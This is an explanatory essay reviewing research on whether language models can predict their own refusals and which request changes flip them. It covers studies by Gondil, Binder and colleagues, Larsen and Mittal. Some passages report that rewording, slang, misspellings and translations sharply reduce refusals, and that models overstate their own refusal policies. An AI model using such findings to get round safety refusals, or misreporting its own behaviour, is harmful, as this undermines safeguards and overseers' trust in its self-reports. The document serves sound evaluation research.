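# Can language models predict which changes to a request would change their refusal?

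## What it means to ask a model whether a changed request would still be refused

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests, but their developers also train them to refuse some, chiefly those that could cause harm. A model refuses when it declines all or part of a request. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a poem mocking a colleague, to read out at an office party. The chatbot declines and offers to write something friendlier. The user might then ask whether it would still decline if the colleague were a made-up character.

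Anyone can check the answer to this follow-up question by sending the chatbot the changed request in a new conversation and seeing whether it refuses. Researchers use this method to test how well models predict their own behaviour, mostly for decisions other than refusals, though a few experiments cover refusals.

Asking is useful because a stated reason for refusing one request implies how the model should respond to others. If the chatbot's stated reason is that the poem could humiliate a real person, it should agree to write the same poem about a fictional one, and translating the request into French should make no difference. If its stated reason is an objection to mockery in general, it should refuse the fictional version too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) test explanations this way in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* In their example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles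 can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. The explanation implies that the model would also answer "yes" for penguins, which the experimenter can check. They call the property they measure counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict behaviour on changed inputs.

Models often give reasons when they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the reasons given in the refusals. About 70% of the refusals cited ethical grounds such as harm or illegality, and 23% gave no reason. Reading an ethical reason does not show whether it influenced the refusal. A better test is to change the part of the request that the reason mentions and see whether the model still refuses.

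### Three questions of rising difficulty

The easiest question to ask a model is whether it will refuse a given request. Gondil (2026) asked four models this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* The model makes one prediction about one input, and many inputs are so plainly harmless or harmful that the prediction is not hard.

It is harder for a model to predict whether it would refuse a variant, meaning a version of the request with changes to, for example, the wording, the stated purpose or the user's role. Knowing which topics are generally sensitive helps less here because the request and its variant usually share a topic, so the model has to predict the effect of the change. Some experiments make the change by deleting a cue, a marked part of the input such as a hint or a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that describes the user. In *Introspective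 Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions of the form "If the cue were removed, how would the assistant's answer change?"

The hardest question is what smallest change to the request would reverse the model's answer. The model has to find this change itself, and the one it proposes may fail to reverse the decision or may alter far more than necessary. Turning the mocking poem into an affectionate poem about a fictional character would surely get it written, but it would not show which part of the request the model objected to. The idea comes from work on automated decisions in general. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an ideal explanation of a decision alters the inputs as little as possible while still changing the outcome, although several different changes may often tell people more than the single nearest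 one. A change in income on a loan application can be measured, but there is no obvious way to measure whether making a colleague fictional is a smaller change than making him a manager. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asks models this question about decisions with numerical inputs, such as the price of a house given its area and number of bedrooms, but not about refusals.

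### Finding out what the model does

To score a forecast, an experimenter has to find out what the model does when it actually receives the request. After recording the forecast, the experimenter sends the request in a fresh context, a new conversation with no trace of the forecast. A chatbot generates each reply from everything earlier in the conversation, so a model that has just written "I would refuse" may refuse partly because of those words. The experimenter repeats the run many times and calculates the refusal rate, the share of runs of the same input in which the model refuses. The experimenter then does the same for the variant, and the difference between the two rates measures the effect of the change. If the model's usual response goes from refusing to complying, or the reverse, the change has caused a flip.

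Running each request once would take less computation, but models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how this affects refusals by running each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four small open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

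For one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a small number of runs would give the same answer as the majority of all 20. One run agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. At temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next word, one run agreed with the majority at that temperature 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

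Detecting a flip takes two measurements, one of the request and one of its variant. If each had an independent 7.5% chance of error, about 14 of every 100 pairs of single runs would show a difference unrelated to the change. Real flips may be rarer than that. The noise is also worst for borderline requests, which a small change is most likely to flip. Of the 112 prompts that Larsen classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Larsen tested only models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

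It is also hard to decide what counts as a refusal. A chatbot may do half of what the user asked, or say that it cannot help and then help anyway. Li and colleagues therefore label a response only by how much of the request it carries out: all of it (full compliance), a recognisable part (partial compliance) or none (non-compliance). Under this rule, a chatbot that writes a kind poem instead of the mocking one has not complied. In 39% of the refusals in their data, the chatbot carried out some safer alternative.

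Other researchers define refusal differently. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, counts only direct refusals and non-responses in its main refusal rate, and reports partial compliance and evasive answers separately as "soft refusal". *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "partial refusal" for a response that complies but adds a disclaimer or an ethical remark. Such a response would probably count as compliance under Li and colleagues' rule.

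How a study counts partial answers can change its results considerably, so two studies of the same model can disagree without either having made a mistake. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of Larsen's prompts changed label at least once. The figure dropped to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. In Gondil's study, the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 percentage points depending on whether partial refusals counted as refusals.

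### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter asks a chatbot for a mocking poem about a colleague ten times, each time in a fresh context, and the chatbot refuses nine times. The experimenter then runs four variants of the request ten times each.

To decide which changes count, the experimenter needs a threshold. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, published one for testing how edits to a prompt affect many kinds of behaviour, such as coding mistakes. They collect 30 responses per prompt. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 points or less. Edits that land in between count as neither. Applied to the poem, the rule gives these verdicts:

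| Variant | Refusals in 10 runs | Shift from the original | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague is fictional | 1 | 80 points | Flip |
| The colleague asked for the poem himself | 5 | 40 points | Undecided |
| The same request in French | 9 | 0 points | No change |
| A manager instead of a colleague | 8 | 10 points | No change |

Only the variant with a fictional colleague produces a flip. The variant in which the colleague asked for the poem clearly changes the number of refusals, but the chatbot then refuses half the time, so it no longer has a usual response.

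Ten runs keep the arithmetic simple but are too few for firm verdicts. If the two refusal rates are p₁ and p₂ and each comes from n runs, the standard error of their difference is √[(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))/n]. For the colleague who asked for the poem, this is √[(0.09 + 0.25)/10], or about 18 points. A 95% interval (about two standard errors each way) runs from roughly 4 to 76 points, so the real effect could be almost nothing or a clear flip. With 30 runs and the same rates, the interval would be 19 to 61 points, which still includes the threshold. The result for the fictional colleague is more certain, because even with ten runs the interval starts at about 54 points. For the manager, the measured shift was 10 points, but the real one could be 40.

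Now suppose the chatbot had forecast that it would write the poem about a fictional colleague, but would still refuse to write it in French or about a manager. All three forecasts would be correct. They would also fit an objection to hurting a real person, which is some evidence that the objection describes what the chatbot does. A yes-or-no forecast for the case where the colleague asked for the poem could not be scored as right or wrong.

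### When almost nothing changes

Accuracy is a misleading score here because most changes to a request don't change the response. If five of 100 variants flip the response, a forecaster that always answers "no change" is 95% accurate but finds none of the flips. A forecaster that finds four of the five flips but raises six false alarms makes seven errors, so it is only 93% accurate. Yet only the second forecaster is useful to someone who wants to know which changes would flip the response.

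Researchers call the first forecaster's score, obtained by always giving the most common answer, the majority baseline. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model that continues number sequences and produces an even number 80% of the time. Anyone who always guesses "even" is right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the particular sequence. The paper counts a model's forecasts of itself as a failure if they do no better than this baseline.

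One remedy is to score flips and non-flips separately. Guo and colleagues do this with the F1 score, which combines the share of real flips that a forecaster finds with the share of its flip forecasts that are correct. The forecaster that always answers "no change" gets an F1 of 0 on flips, while the one that finds four out of five flips gets 0.53. A second remedy is to choose the test cases so that both answers are common. Karvonen and colleagues take up to two edits that changed each behaviour they investigate and up to two that did not.

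Refusals are especially prone to this problem. Guo and colleagues varied the description of the user in the system prompt and found that cases where the change caused the model to refuse were "extremely rare". The model they trained to forecast its own responses never learned to predict that outcome. They also warn that if a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt regardless of the system prompt, the correct forecast is nearly always "no change", and training teaches the model to repeat that answer.

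### Forecasting oneself and forecasting another

In self-prediction, a model forecasts how it would behave on an input that the question only describes. Binder and colleagues gave models a prompt and asked about a property of the answer they would produce, such as whether it would be an even number, then ran the prompt separately to check. They didn't ask for the answer itself because a model could produce it by ignoring the words around the prompt. Whether a response would be a refusal is also a property of this kind, though not one they used.

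In cross-prediction, one model predicts another's behaviour. Binder and colleagues used it as a control to test whether a model has any advantage in predicting its own behaviour. If another model predicts that behaviour equally well, the first model's success may come only from what both can work out from the request.

An advantage that remains after this comparison would suggest privileged access, which is information about a model that the model can use but an equally well-informed outside observer cannot. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires this comparison, in which a model with privileged access should do better than another model given the same prompt and text. The invented chatbot's three correct forecasts would not meet this requirement, since most people would have guessed that a fictional target makes the poem more acceptable.

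### Changes that look irrelevant

Some changes that seem irrelevant to whether a request is acceptable still affect refusals. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) assembled about 10,000 harmless prompts by rewording 2,000 originals, and found models that accept one phrasing and refuse a close paraphrase. Their similarity threshold was fairly low, so some pairs may differ in more than wording.

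Personas can also affect refusals. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to classify texts while playing a person of a given race, religion, gender or disability, and reported the results in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. Some personas, such as a Black person or a transgender woman, drew more refusals than others. But the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, and several of the newer models almost never refused. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated persona effects.

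A change to a request can also make refusal more likely when common sense suggests the opposite. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, asked small open models to extract the key information from paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. When the user claimed to be legal counsel for a national supreme court, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% on the English texts, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% on the German texts. A forecaster relying on common sense would also have had no reason to expect the language to matter.

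## Predicting the refusal of a single request

In March 2026, Gondil tested how well four models predict their own responses to unchanged requests. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta.

Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, including weapons, drugs, fraud, self-harm and hate speech. Each topic had requests at five levels of harm, from clearly safe educational questions (level 1) through borderline requests (level 3) to clearly harmful ones (level 5), which came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Each topic had ten requests at level 3 and five at every other level. Gondil added two paraphrases of each request, making 900 wordings.

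For each wording, Gondil first asked the model whether it would refuse and, on scales from 1 to 5, how confident it was and how harmful the request was. The prompt quoted the request and described it as something a user might send to an AI assistant. Gondil then sent the same wording to the model as a real request in a fresh context. An automated classifier sorted each response into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The main analysis counted both full and partial refusals as refusals.

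### Hits, misses and false alarms

A forecast can turn out in four ways. It is a hit if the model forecasts a refusal and then refuses, and a false alarm if it forecasts a refusal and then complies. It is a miss if the model forecasts compliance and then refuses, and a correct rejection if it forecasts compliance and complies. Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and 3 misses. Its other published scores imply the remaining two counts:

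| | Sonnet 4 refused | Sonnet 4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast a refusal | 233 hits | 60 false alarms |
| Forecast compliance | 3 misses | 604 correct rejections |

Its accuracy was therefore (233 + 604)/900, or 93.0%. Always forecasting compliance would have scored 74%.

A model's accuracy depends on how well it distinguishes the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and on how readily it forecasts refusal. Gondil separates the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. The theory assumes that the model scores each request by how likely a refusal seems, and forecasts a refusal when the score passes a cutoff. The scores of requests it later refuses form one bell curve, and the scores of requests it answers form another. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the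 forecasts are no better than guesses. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the cutoff is low, so the model forecasts refusal too readily.

Both numbers come from two rates. The hit rate is the share of real refusals that the model forecast, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it forecast a refusal:

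d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Gondil adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Sonnet 4's hit rate is then 233.5/237, or 98.5%, which gives a z of 2.18. Its false-alarm rate is 60.5/665, or 9.1%, which gives a z of −1.33. So d′ is 2.18 + 1.33 = 3.51, and c is −½ (2.18 − 1.33), or about −0.42.

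These are the results for all four models:

| Model | Accuracy | d′ | c | Calibration error | Share of forecasts at confidence 5 | Accuracy at confidence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 | 85.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 65.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 79.1% | 76.3% |

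Nearly all of Sonnet 4's errors were predictions of refusal for requests it went on to answer. Its predictions of compliance were right 99.5% of the time, but its predictions of refusal were right only 80% of the time. GPT-5.2's errors were more balanced, with 45 wrong predictions of refusal and 55 wrong predictions of compliance.

Gondil takes the gap between the two Claude models as a sign that newer models represent their safety policies more explicitly. The d′ values don't support this, because the older model's is higher. Sonnet 4.5 scored better because its cutoff was higher, which helps when a model answers most requests.

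### Why Llama came last

Llama's d′ is close to that of the Claude models, yet one in five of its forecasts was wrong because its cutoff favors predicting refusal. With a d′ of 3.29 and a criterion of −0.86, a model forecasts about 99% of its refusals but also predicts refusal for about 22% of the requests it answers. With the same d′ and a criterion of 0, it would be right about 95% of the time on both kinds of request. Llama may therefore rank requests well by how likely it is to refuse them and still predict refusal for far too many of them.

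Llama's published figures are not quite consistent, however. Its forecasts were right on only 68.7% of the requests that it rarely or never refused, which means a false-alarm rate of about 31% instead of 22%. On the clear cases alone, that would put its d′ at about 2.8. The share of requests that Llama refused is also unclear, since its d′, criterion and accuracy together imply about 8%, while its accuracy on each group of requests implies about 40%. Either way, Llama forecast refusal much too often, but the evidence that it discriminates as well as the Claude models is weaker than its published d′ implies.

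### Confidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that forecasts made with 90% confidence come true about 90% of the time. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence rating to 85% of its forecasts. It was right on 98.3% of those and about 80% of the rest. Gondil suggests that a company could trust the confident forecasts and pass the others to a person. With Sonnet 4.5, that person would review about 15% of the requests and catch roughly two-thirds of the wrong forecasts.

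The same plan would do little for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at top confidence. It would do harm for Llama, because Llama's top-confidence forecasts were right 76.3% of the time, while its less confident ones must have been right about 94% of the time.

### Requests that a model refuses only sometimes

The models predicted their own refusals least accurately on requests they handled inconsistently. Gondil grouped the requests by how often each model refused them across different wordings. The Claude models were inconsistent on 32 to 38 of the 300 requests, GPT-5.2 on 75 and Llama on 18. On these requests, the Claude models' forecasts were right 75% to 79% of the time, GPT-5.2's 66% to 69%, and Llama's 56% to 67%. On requests that they always or never refused, the Claude models and GPT-5.2 were right at least 94% of the time.

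The arithmetic of the test explains much of this drop. Each request had three wordings, and the model normally answered each wording once, so in an inconsistent request one response differed from the other two. A model that makes the same forecast for all three wordings of such a request can be right on at most two, or 67%. GPT-5.2 did about that well. Gondil accepts that variable behaviour is harder to predict and does not treat the drop as a failure of self-knowledge.

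Gondil also reports that d′ falls by 40% to 75% near the boundary. GPT-5.2's d′, for instance, falls from 1.78 on safe requests to 0.51 on requests that it usually answered but sometimes refused. This comparison does not work because the safe group contains no refusals, so there is no hit rate to measure. A request counted as safe only if the model refused it at most 20% of the time, which with three responses means never. The correction for extreme rates turns zero hits out of zero refusals into 0.5/1, or 50%, and z(50%) is 0. The 1.78 therefore reflects only GPT-5.2's low false-alarm rate on those requests (about 3.6%), not its ability to predict a refusal.

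Three responses per request also undermine Gondil's conclusion that models rarely face true ambiguity and switch fairly sharply from answering to refusing. Gondil infers this because almost no requests, at most one per model, had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But three responses can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a request that a model refuses exactly half the time would never fall in that range. All three responses would agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise the rate would be 33% or 67%. The one exception, a question to Sonnet 4.5 about the chemical ratios in common explosives, had a rate of 50%, which is possible only with an even number of responses.

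Larsen ran each prompt 20 times and found that, for 7.9% of the harmful prompts, the most common label covered only 40% to 60% of the runs. This percentage may not hold for larger models, but the result shows that a design with more runs can find ambiguous requests.

The models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests in Gondil's set (level 3), compared with 57% of those at level 4, which Gondil describes as "likely harmful". Sonnet 4's forecasts were wrong 20.7% of the time at level 4 and 9.0% of the time at level 3, where always forecasting compliance would have been wrong only 0.3% of the time.

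It is unclear why Sonnet 4 expected to refuse requests that it answered. Gondil suggests that it recognises the requests as harmful but has a higher threshold for refusing than it predicts. The question may also encourage caution, because it mentions refusal and harm before the model has tried to help. Varying the wording of the question would test this.

### Does accuracy show self-knowledge?

Gondil concludes that safety training gives models partial access to their own sense of what is harmful. But the study has no cross-prediction to support this, because it never had one model predict another's refusals, such as Sonnet 4 predicting GPT-5.2's.

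A general sense of what is harmful could produce most of these results. Sonnet 4 refused 236 of the 900 wordings, and the published rates suggest that these were nearly all of the 150 at level 5, about 86 of the 150 at level 4, and almost none below. Predicting refusal at levels 4 and 5 and compliance at all others, using only the harm levels that Gondil assigned, would have been right about 93% of the time, which matches Sonnet 4's own score.

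*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained simple classifiers to predict from a prompt's text whether ChatGPT would refuse it. The classifiers had no access to ChatGPT's internal workings. The strongest predictors included the names of controversial figures, plural words for demographic groups, and insulting adjectives such as "stupid". Predicting a refusal from the prompt was harder than recognising one in the response.

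Gondil's comparisons between topics are also uncertain. GPT-5.2's forecasts were right less often on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%) than on weapons, where the models' scores ranged from 85.6% to 91.9%. Gondil nevertheless calls weapons the hardest topic for every model, perhaps because questions about history or chemistry overlap with harmful ones. With about 90 forecasts per topic, each of these scores has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so small differences between topics may be due to chance.

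### What counts as a refusal

The forecast question, "Will you refuse to answer this request?", does not specify whether a response that declines one part and helps with another counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often gave such responses, while Llama usually either refused outright or complied. When Gondil rescored the same forecasts and responses, counting only full refusals, Llama's accuracy went from 80.0% to 79.7%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

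The 56.8% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. GPT-5.2's scores imply that it forecast about 345 refusals. If it had never fully refused, all of those forecasts would have been wrong and the other 555 right, for an accuracy of about 62%. Its accuracy could be lower than that only if most of its full refusals were of requests it had expected to answer. So the exact size of the drop is doubtful, but the ranking clearly depends on a definition of refusal that the models were not given.

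The classifier also adds some error. Gondil checked 100 of its labels by hand and found full agreement on the clearly safe requests, but says that the boundary cases need a formal human check. In Larsen's study, two judge models labelled the same responses from two small models and agreed on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. A judge that mislabels responses would lower the score of even a model that predicted its own behaviour perfectly.

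### What the paraphrases show about variants

Gondil's data include small changes to 300 requests, in the form of paraphrases. The Claude models gave the same kind of response to all three wordings of 87% to 89% of the requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. When one response out of three differs, two of the three pairs of wordings get different responses. Two wordings of the same request therefore got different responses about 7% to 8% of the time from the Claude models and 17% of the time from GPT-5.2. Someone who always predicted "no change" would be right about 92% of the time for the Claude models.

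Gondil never asked the models whether a rewording would change their response. The models forecast their response to each wording separately, and the analysis does not show whether the forecasts changed when the responses did. Weak evidence, from only about 100 responses per model, suggests that they sometimes changed together. The Claude models scored 75% to 79% on the inconsistent requests, and a model that gave the same forecast for every wording of a request could have scored at most 67%. Their forecasts must therefore have differed between wordings and matched the responses more often than chance would suggest.

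Each wording ran only once, so the data also can't show whether a model refused one paraphrase and not another because of the wording or because of randomness in its output. Paraphrases keep the meaning the same, and Gondil did not vary the purpose or the user, so the data don't test whether a model can predict the effect of a new purpose or a different user.

Larger changes of wording can greatly reduce refusals. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policy on each of 45 categories of harmful request, and compared these policies with the models' responses to test prompts. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful prompts but only 23% of the altered versions, which included slang, misspellings and translations. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the refusal rate fell from 94% to 75%. The study may overstate these drops, because it began labelling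 each response by searching it for 48 set phrases such as "I cannot". If the phrases were all in English, a refusal written in Chinese could count as compliance.

The models Mittal tested also overstated how much they refuse, as Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 did in Gondil's experiment. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to refuse every request in 36 of the 45 categories, but overall its behaviour matched its stated rules only about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 said that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. o4-mini matched its stated rules most often, at 80%, but it gave no usable rule for 13 categories, in some cases because it refused to describe its policy. A stated policy is a cruder forecast than the predictions in Gondil's experiment, because it covers a whole category at once. Mittal also notes that the structured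 questions may have pushed models towards absolute answers.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Gondil's experiment on newer models, including in the system cards that developers publish with them. Two later studies come close to repeating it.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. The questions covered mathematics, coding, social bias and safety, and the safety questions were often about whether the model refused. The researchers subtracted a version of the majority baseline from each score, so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 is the maximum. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147. This average covers all four areas, so it does not show how well the models predict refusals.

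One of their examples does concern a refusal. A user claiming to be a sports journalist asked Opus 4.7 which over-the-counter substances bodybuilders abuse, and it answered in all five runs. The researchers then asked it which of three added instructions was most likely to make it refuse. It chose a warning to assume that the user was malicious. In the actual runs, neither that warning nor a note about past harm caused any refusals, but an instruction to answer in a rigid data format caused one refusal in five runs. A single refusal is weak evidence for ranking the three instructions, because another five runs could have come out differently.

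Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, needed questions that Claude Opus 5 would sometimes refuse, mostly requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution. One method was to ask Opus 5 to write questions that it would find hard. Only 22.5% were usable, meaning that Opus 5 refused them in at least one of four runs. GPT-5.6 sol, an OpenAI model, reached 70% after seeing lists of questions that Opus 5 had refused and answered. Jordan concludes that models predict their own refusals poorly. But a model may answer a question that it finds hard, and writing a question that will be refused is a different task from judging an existing one. The comparison was also uneven because GPT-5.6 sol had examples of Opus 5's behaviour to learn from. When it had only a written description of the kind of question required, 10% of its questions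 were usable, compared with 22.5% for Opus 5.

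## Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A fair comparison of two forecasters gives both the same information about the model whose behaviour they forecast, which Jordan's did not. Binder and colleagues made such a comparison in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Later researchers studying privileged access often borrow or dispute their design. Binder and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now several generations old, and report no test on refusals.

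### What they mean by introspection

Binder and colleagues say that a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, while a stronger model M2 does not, even when given M1's training data and the same question. By this definition, a model that reports that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 is not introspecting, because many models would give the same answer. GPT-4o is also not introspecting when it says that it comes from OpenAI, since it probably learned this in training or read it in its prompt. A model that correctly says it is bad at three-digit multiplication might be introspecting, unless its training included many corrections of its arithmetic.

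The definition does not include how M1 obtains the fact. Nobody can apply it literally either, because that would require training M2 on everything M1 has seen. The researchers instead gave M2 examples of M1's behaviour and assumed these would work about as well.

### How the contest works

They ran an ordinary model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, on many prompts and recorded a property of each response. They then trained Llama on about 30,000 questions about how it would respond to a given prompt, with the recorded property as the correct answer. The trained Llama is M1.

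Training had slightly changed how Llama responds to ordinary prompts, so the second model (M2), such as GPT-4o, was trained on the behaviour of the trained Llama (M1) and not of the original. This should have favoured M2, because the test also used M1's behaviour. M2 saw the same number and mix of examples as M1. Its questions were also worded "Suppose you were asked", so it learned to answer as if it were M1.

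Both models then forecast M1's behaviour on tasks that neither had trained on. The training tasks included completing sentences from Wikipedia and continuing lists of countries. The test tasks included continuing lists of animals and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The properties stayed the same, so a model trained to forecast the second character of a Wikipedia completion was tested on forecasting the second character of an animal's name.

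The questions ask for a property of the response, so a model can't succeed just by answering the quoted prompt. If M1 would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct forecast of the response's second character is "u". For number sequences, the question was whether the next number would be even or odd. Other prompts offered a choice, such as between raising prices sharply and objecting that this would be unfair to customers, and the question was whether M1 would take the more wealth-seeking option.

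The models had to answer without any written reasoning, because the researchers expected basic introspection to work without it. This rule also stops a model from writing out its full response and reading the answer from it.

### What the contest found

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as the majority baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of this gain may have come from learning to answer the question at all. Untrained models gave no usable answer to about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes because they said a language model cannot predict its own responses. The researchers scored these failures as wrong.

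Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time after being trained on it. When the two models swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the advantage can't come from one model being better at the task in general. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points, compared with 17 for Llama.

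Training M2 on more examples did not close its gap with M1. The researchers trained GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of another model's behaviour. Its accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%, and its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% when GPT-4 predicted itself. The 35.2% is a little higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, and would reduce Llama's advantage from 17 points to 13.

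Before training, the models' forecasts matched their own behaviour little better than they matched other models' behaviour, and only GPT-4o scored slightly above the majority baseline. If M1 did start with more information about itself than M2 had, it could not yet use that information to answer these questions.

They also tested whether the forecasts matched how often each response occurred, which matters for requests that a model refuses only sometimes. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then forecast that the second character will be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a task of this kind, the average gap between Llama's forecasts and its real frequencies was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3. The training examples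 contained only each model's most likely response, so Llama could not have learned the frequencies from them. But for two of the four properties they checked, Llama showed no clear advantage in calibration.

### Changing the model's behaviour

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o had only memorised facts about itself, in which case it would go on reporting them after its behaviour changed. They took a GPT-4o that had already learned to forecast its own responses and trained it further on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained only ordinary prompts and responses, with no questions about what the model would do. The training also changed GPT-4o's responses to other prompts. For example, if it used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continued it with "China", the correct forecast of the second character changed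 from "o" to "h".

On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones. The result held after the researchers adjusted the test prompts so that the new behaviour was no easier to guess than the old.

This evidence is indirect because no second model tried to forecast the changed behaviour. The models also began to lose their ability to forecast themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 of Claude's responses.

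### Self-simulation

One explanation for these results is self-simulation. When M1 is asked about its response to a prompt, it may work out that response internally, as it would if given the prompt alone, and then extract the property. In the example above, the model would first arrive at "Fuji" and then take the second letter. M2 can do the same, but it would arrive at its own response, which may differ from M1's.

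Self-simulation would explain why the forecasts followed the changed behaviour, since the model would be simulating with its current settings. It would also explain the calibration result if the model simulates a range of possible responses, not just the most likely one. Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check whether this happens. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even if they are right about self-simulation, such a forecast requires only the computation that produces the response, not a representation of that computation.

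Guo and colleagues later studied the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba that they had trained to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one question to another and measured how much each copy shifted the model's answer and its prediction. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 in the model without this training. This suggests that the trained model used much of the same internal activity to answer and to predict.

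The link was weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which it has to imagine. Here, the effects on the answer and the forecast were linked only when activity was copied from a question where the hint mattered into one where it did not.

### Where the method failed

The models failed to beat the majority baseline on properties that depended on a long response, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a response would be. Self-simulation could account for this, because a model can probably compute a word or two internally but not a whole review.

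If that is right, refusals may be easier to predict than reviews, because a chatbot often declines in its opening words. A response that starts by helping but leaves something out later would be harder to predict.

Training also did not give the models broader self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Its overall score was 0.47 before training and 0.48 after. It improved clearly on one task, predicting its own next words, which closely resembled the training. The researchers also found no clear improvement in its ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

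The failure most relevant to refusals came from a test of outside influence. The models had to predict whether they would change an answer if the user replied "Are you sure?", or whether an opinion planted in the question had swayed them. These questions resemble asking whether changing a request would change a refusal, because both concern the effect of a change in the input. On the "Are you sure?" test, Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, against a 50% baseline. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

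### Would the answer change without the hint?

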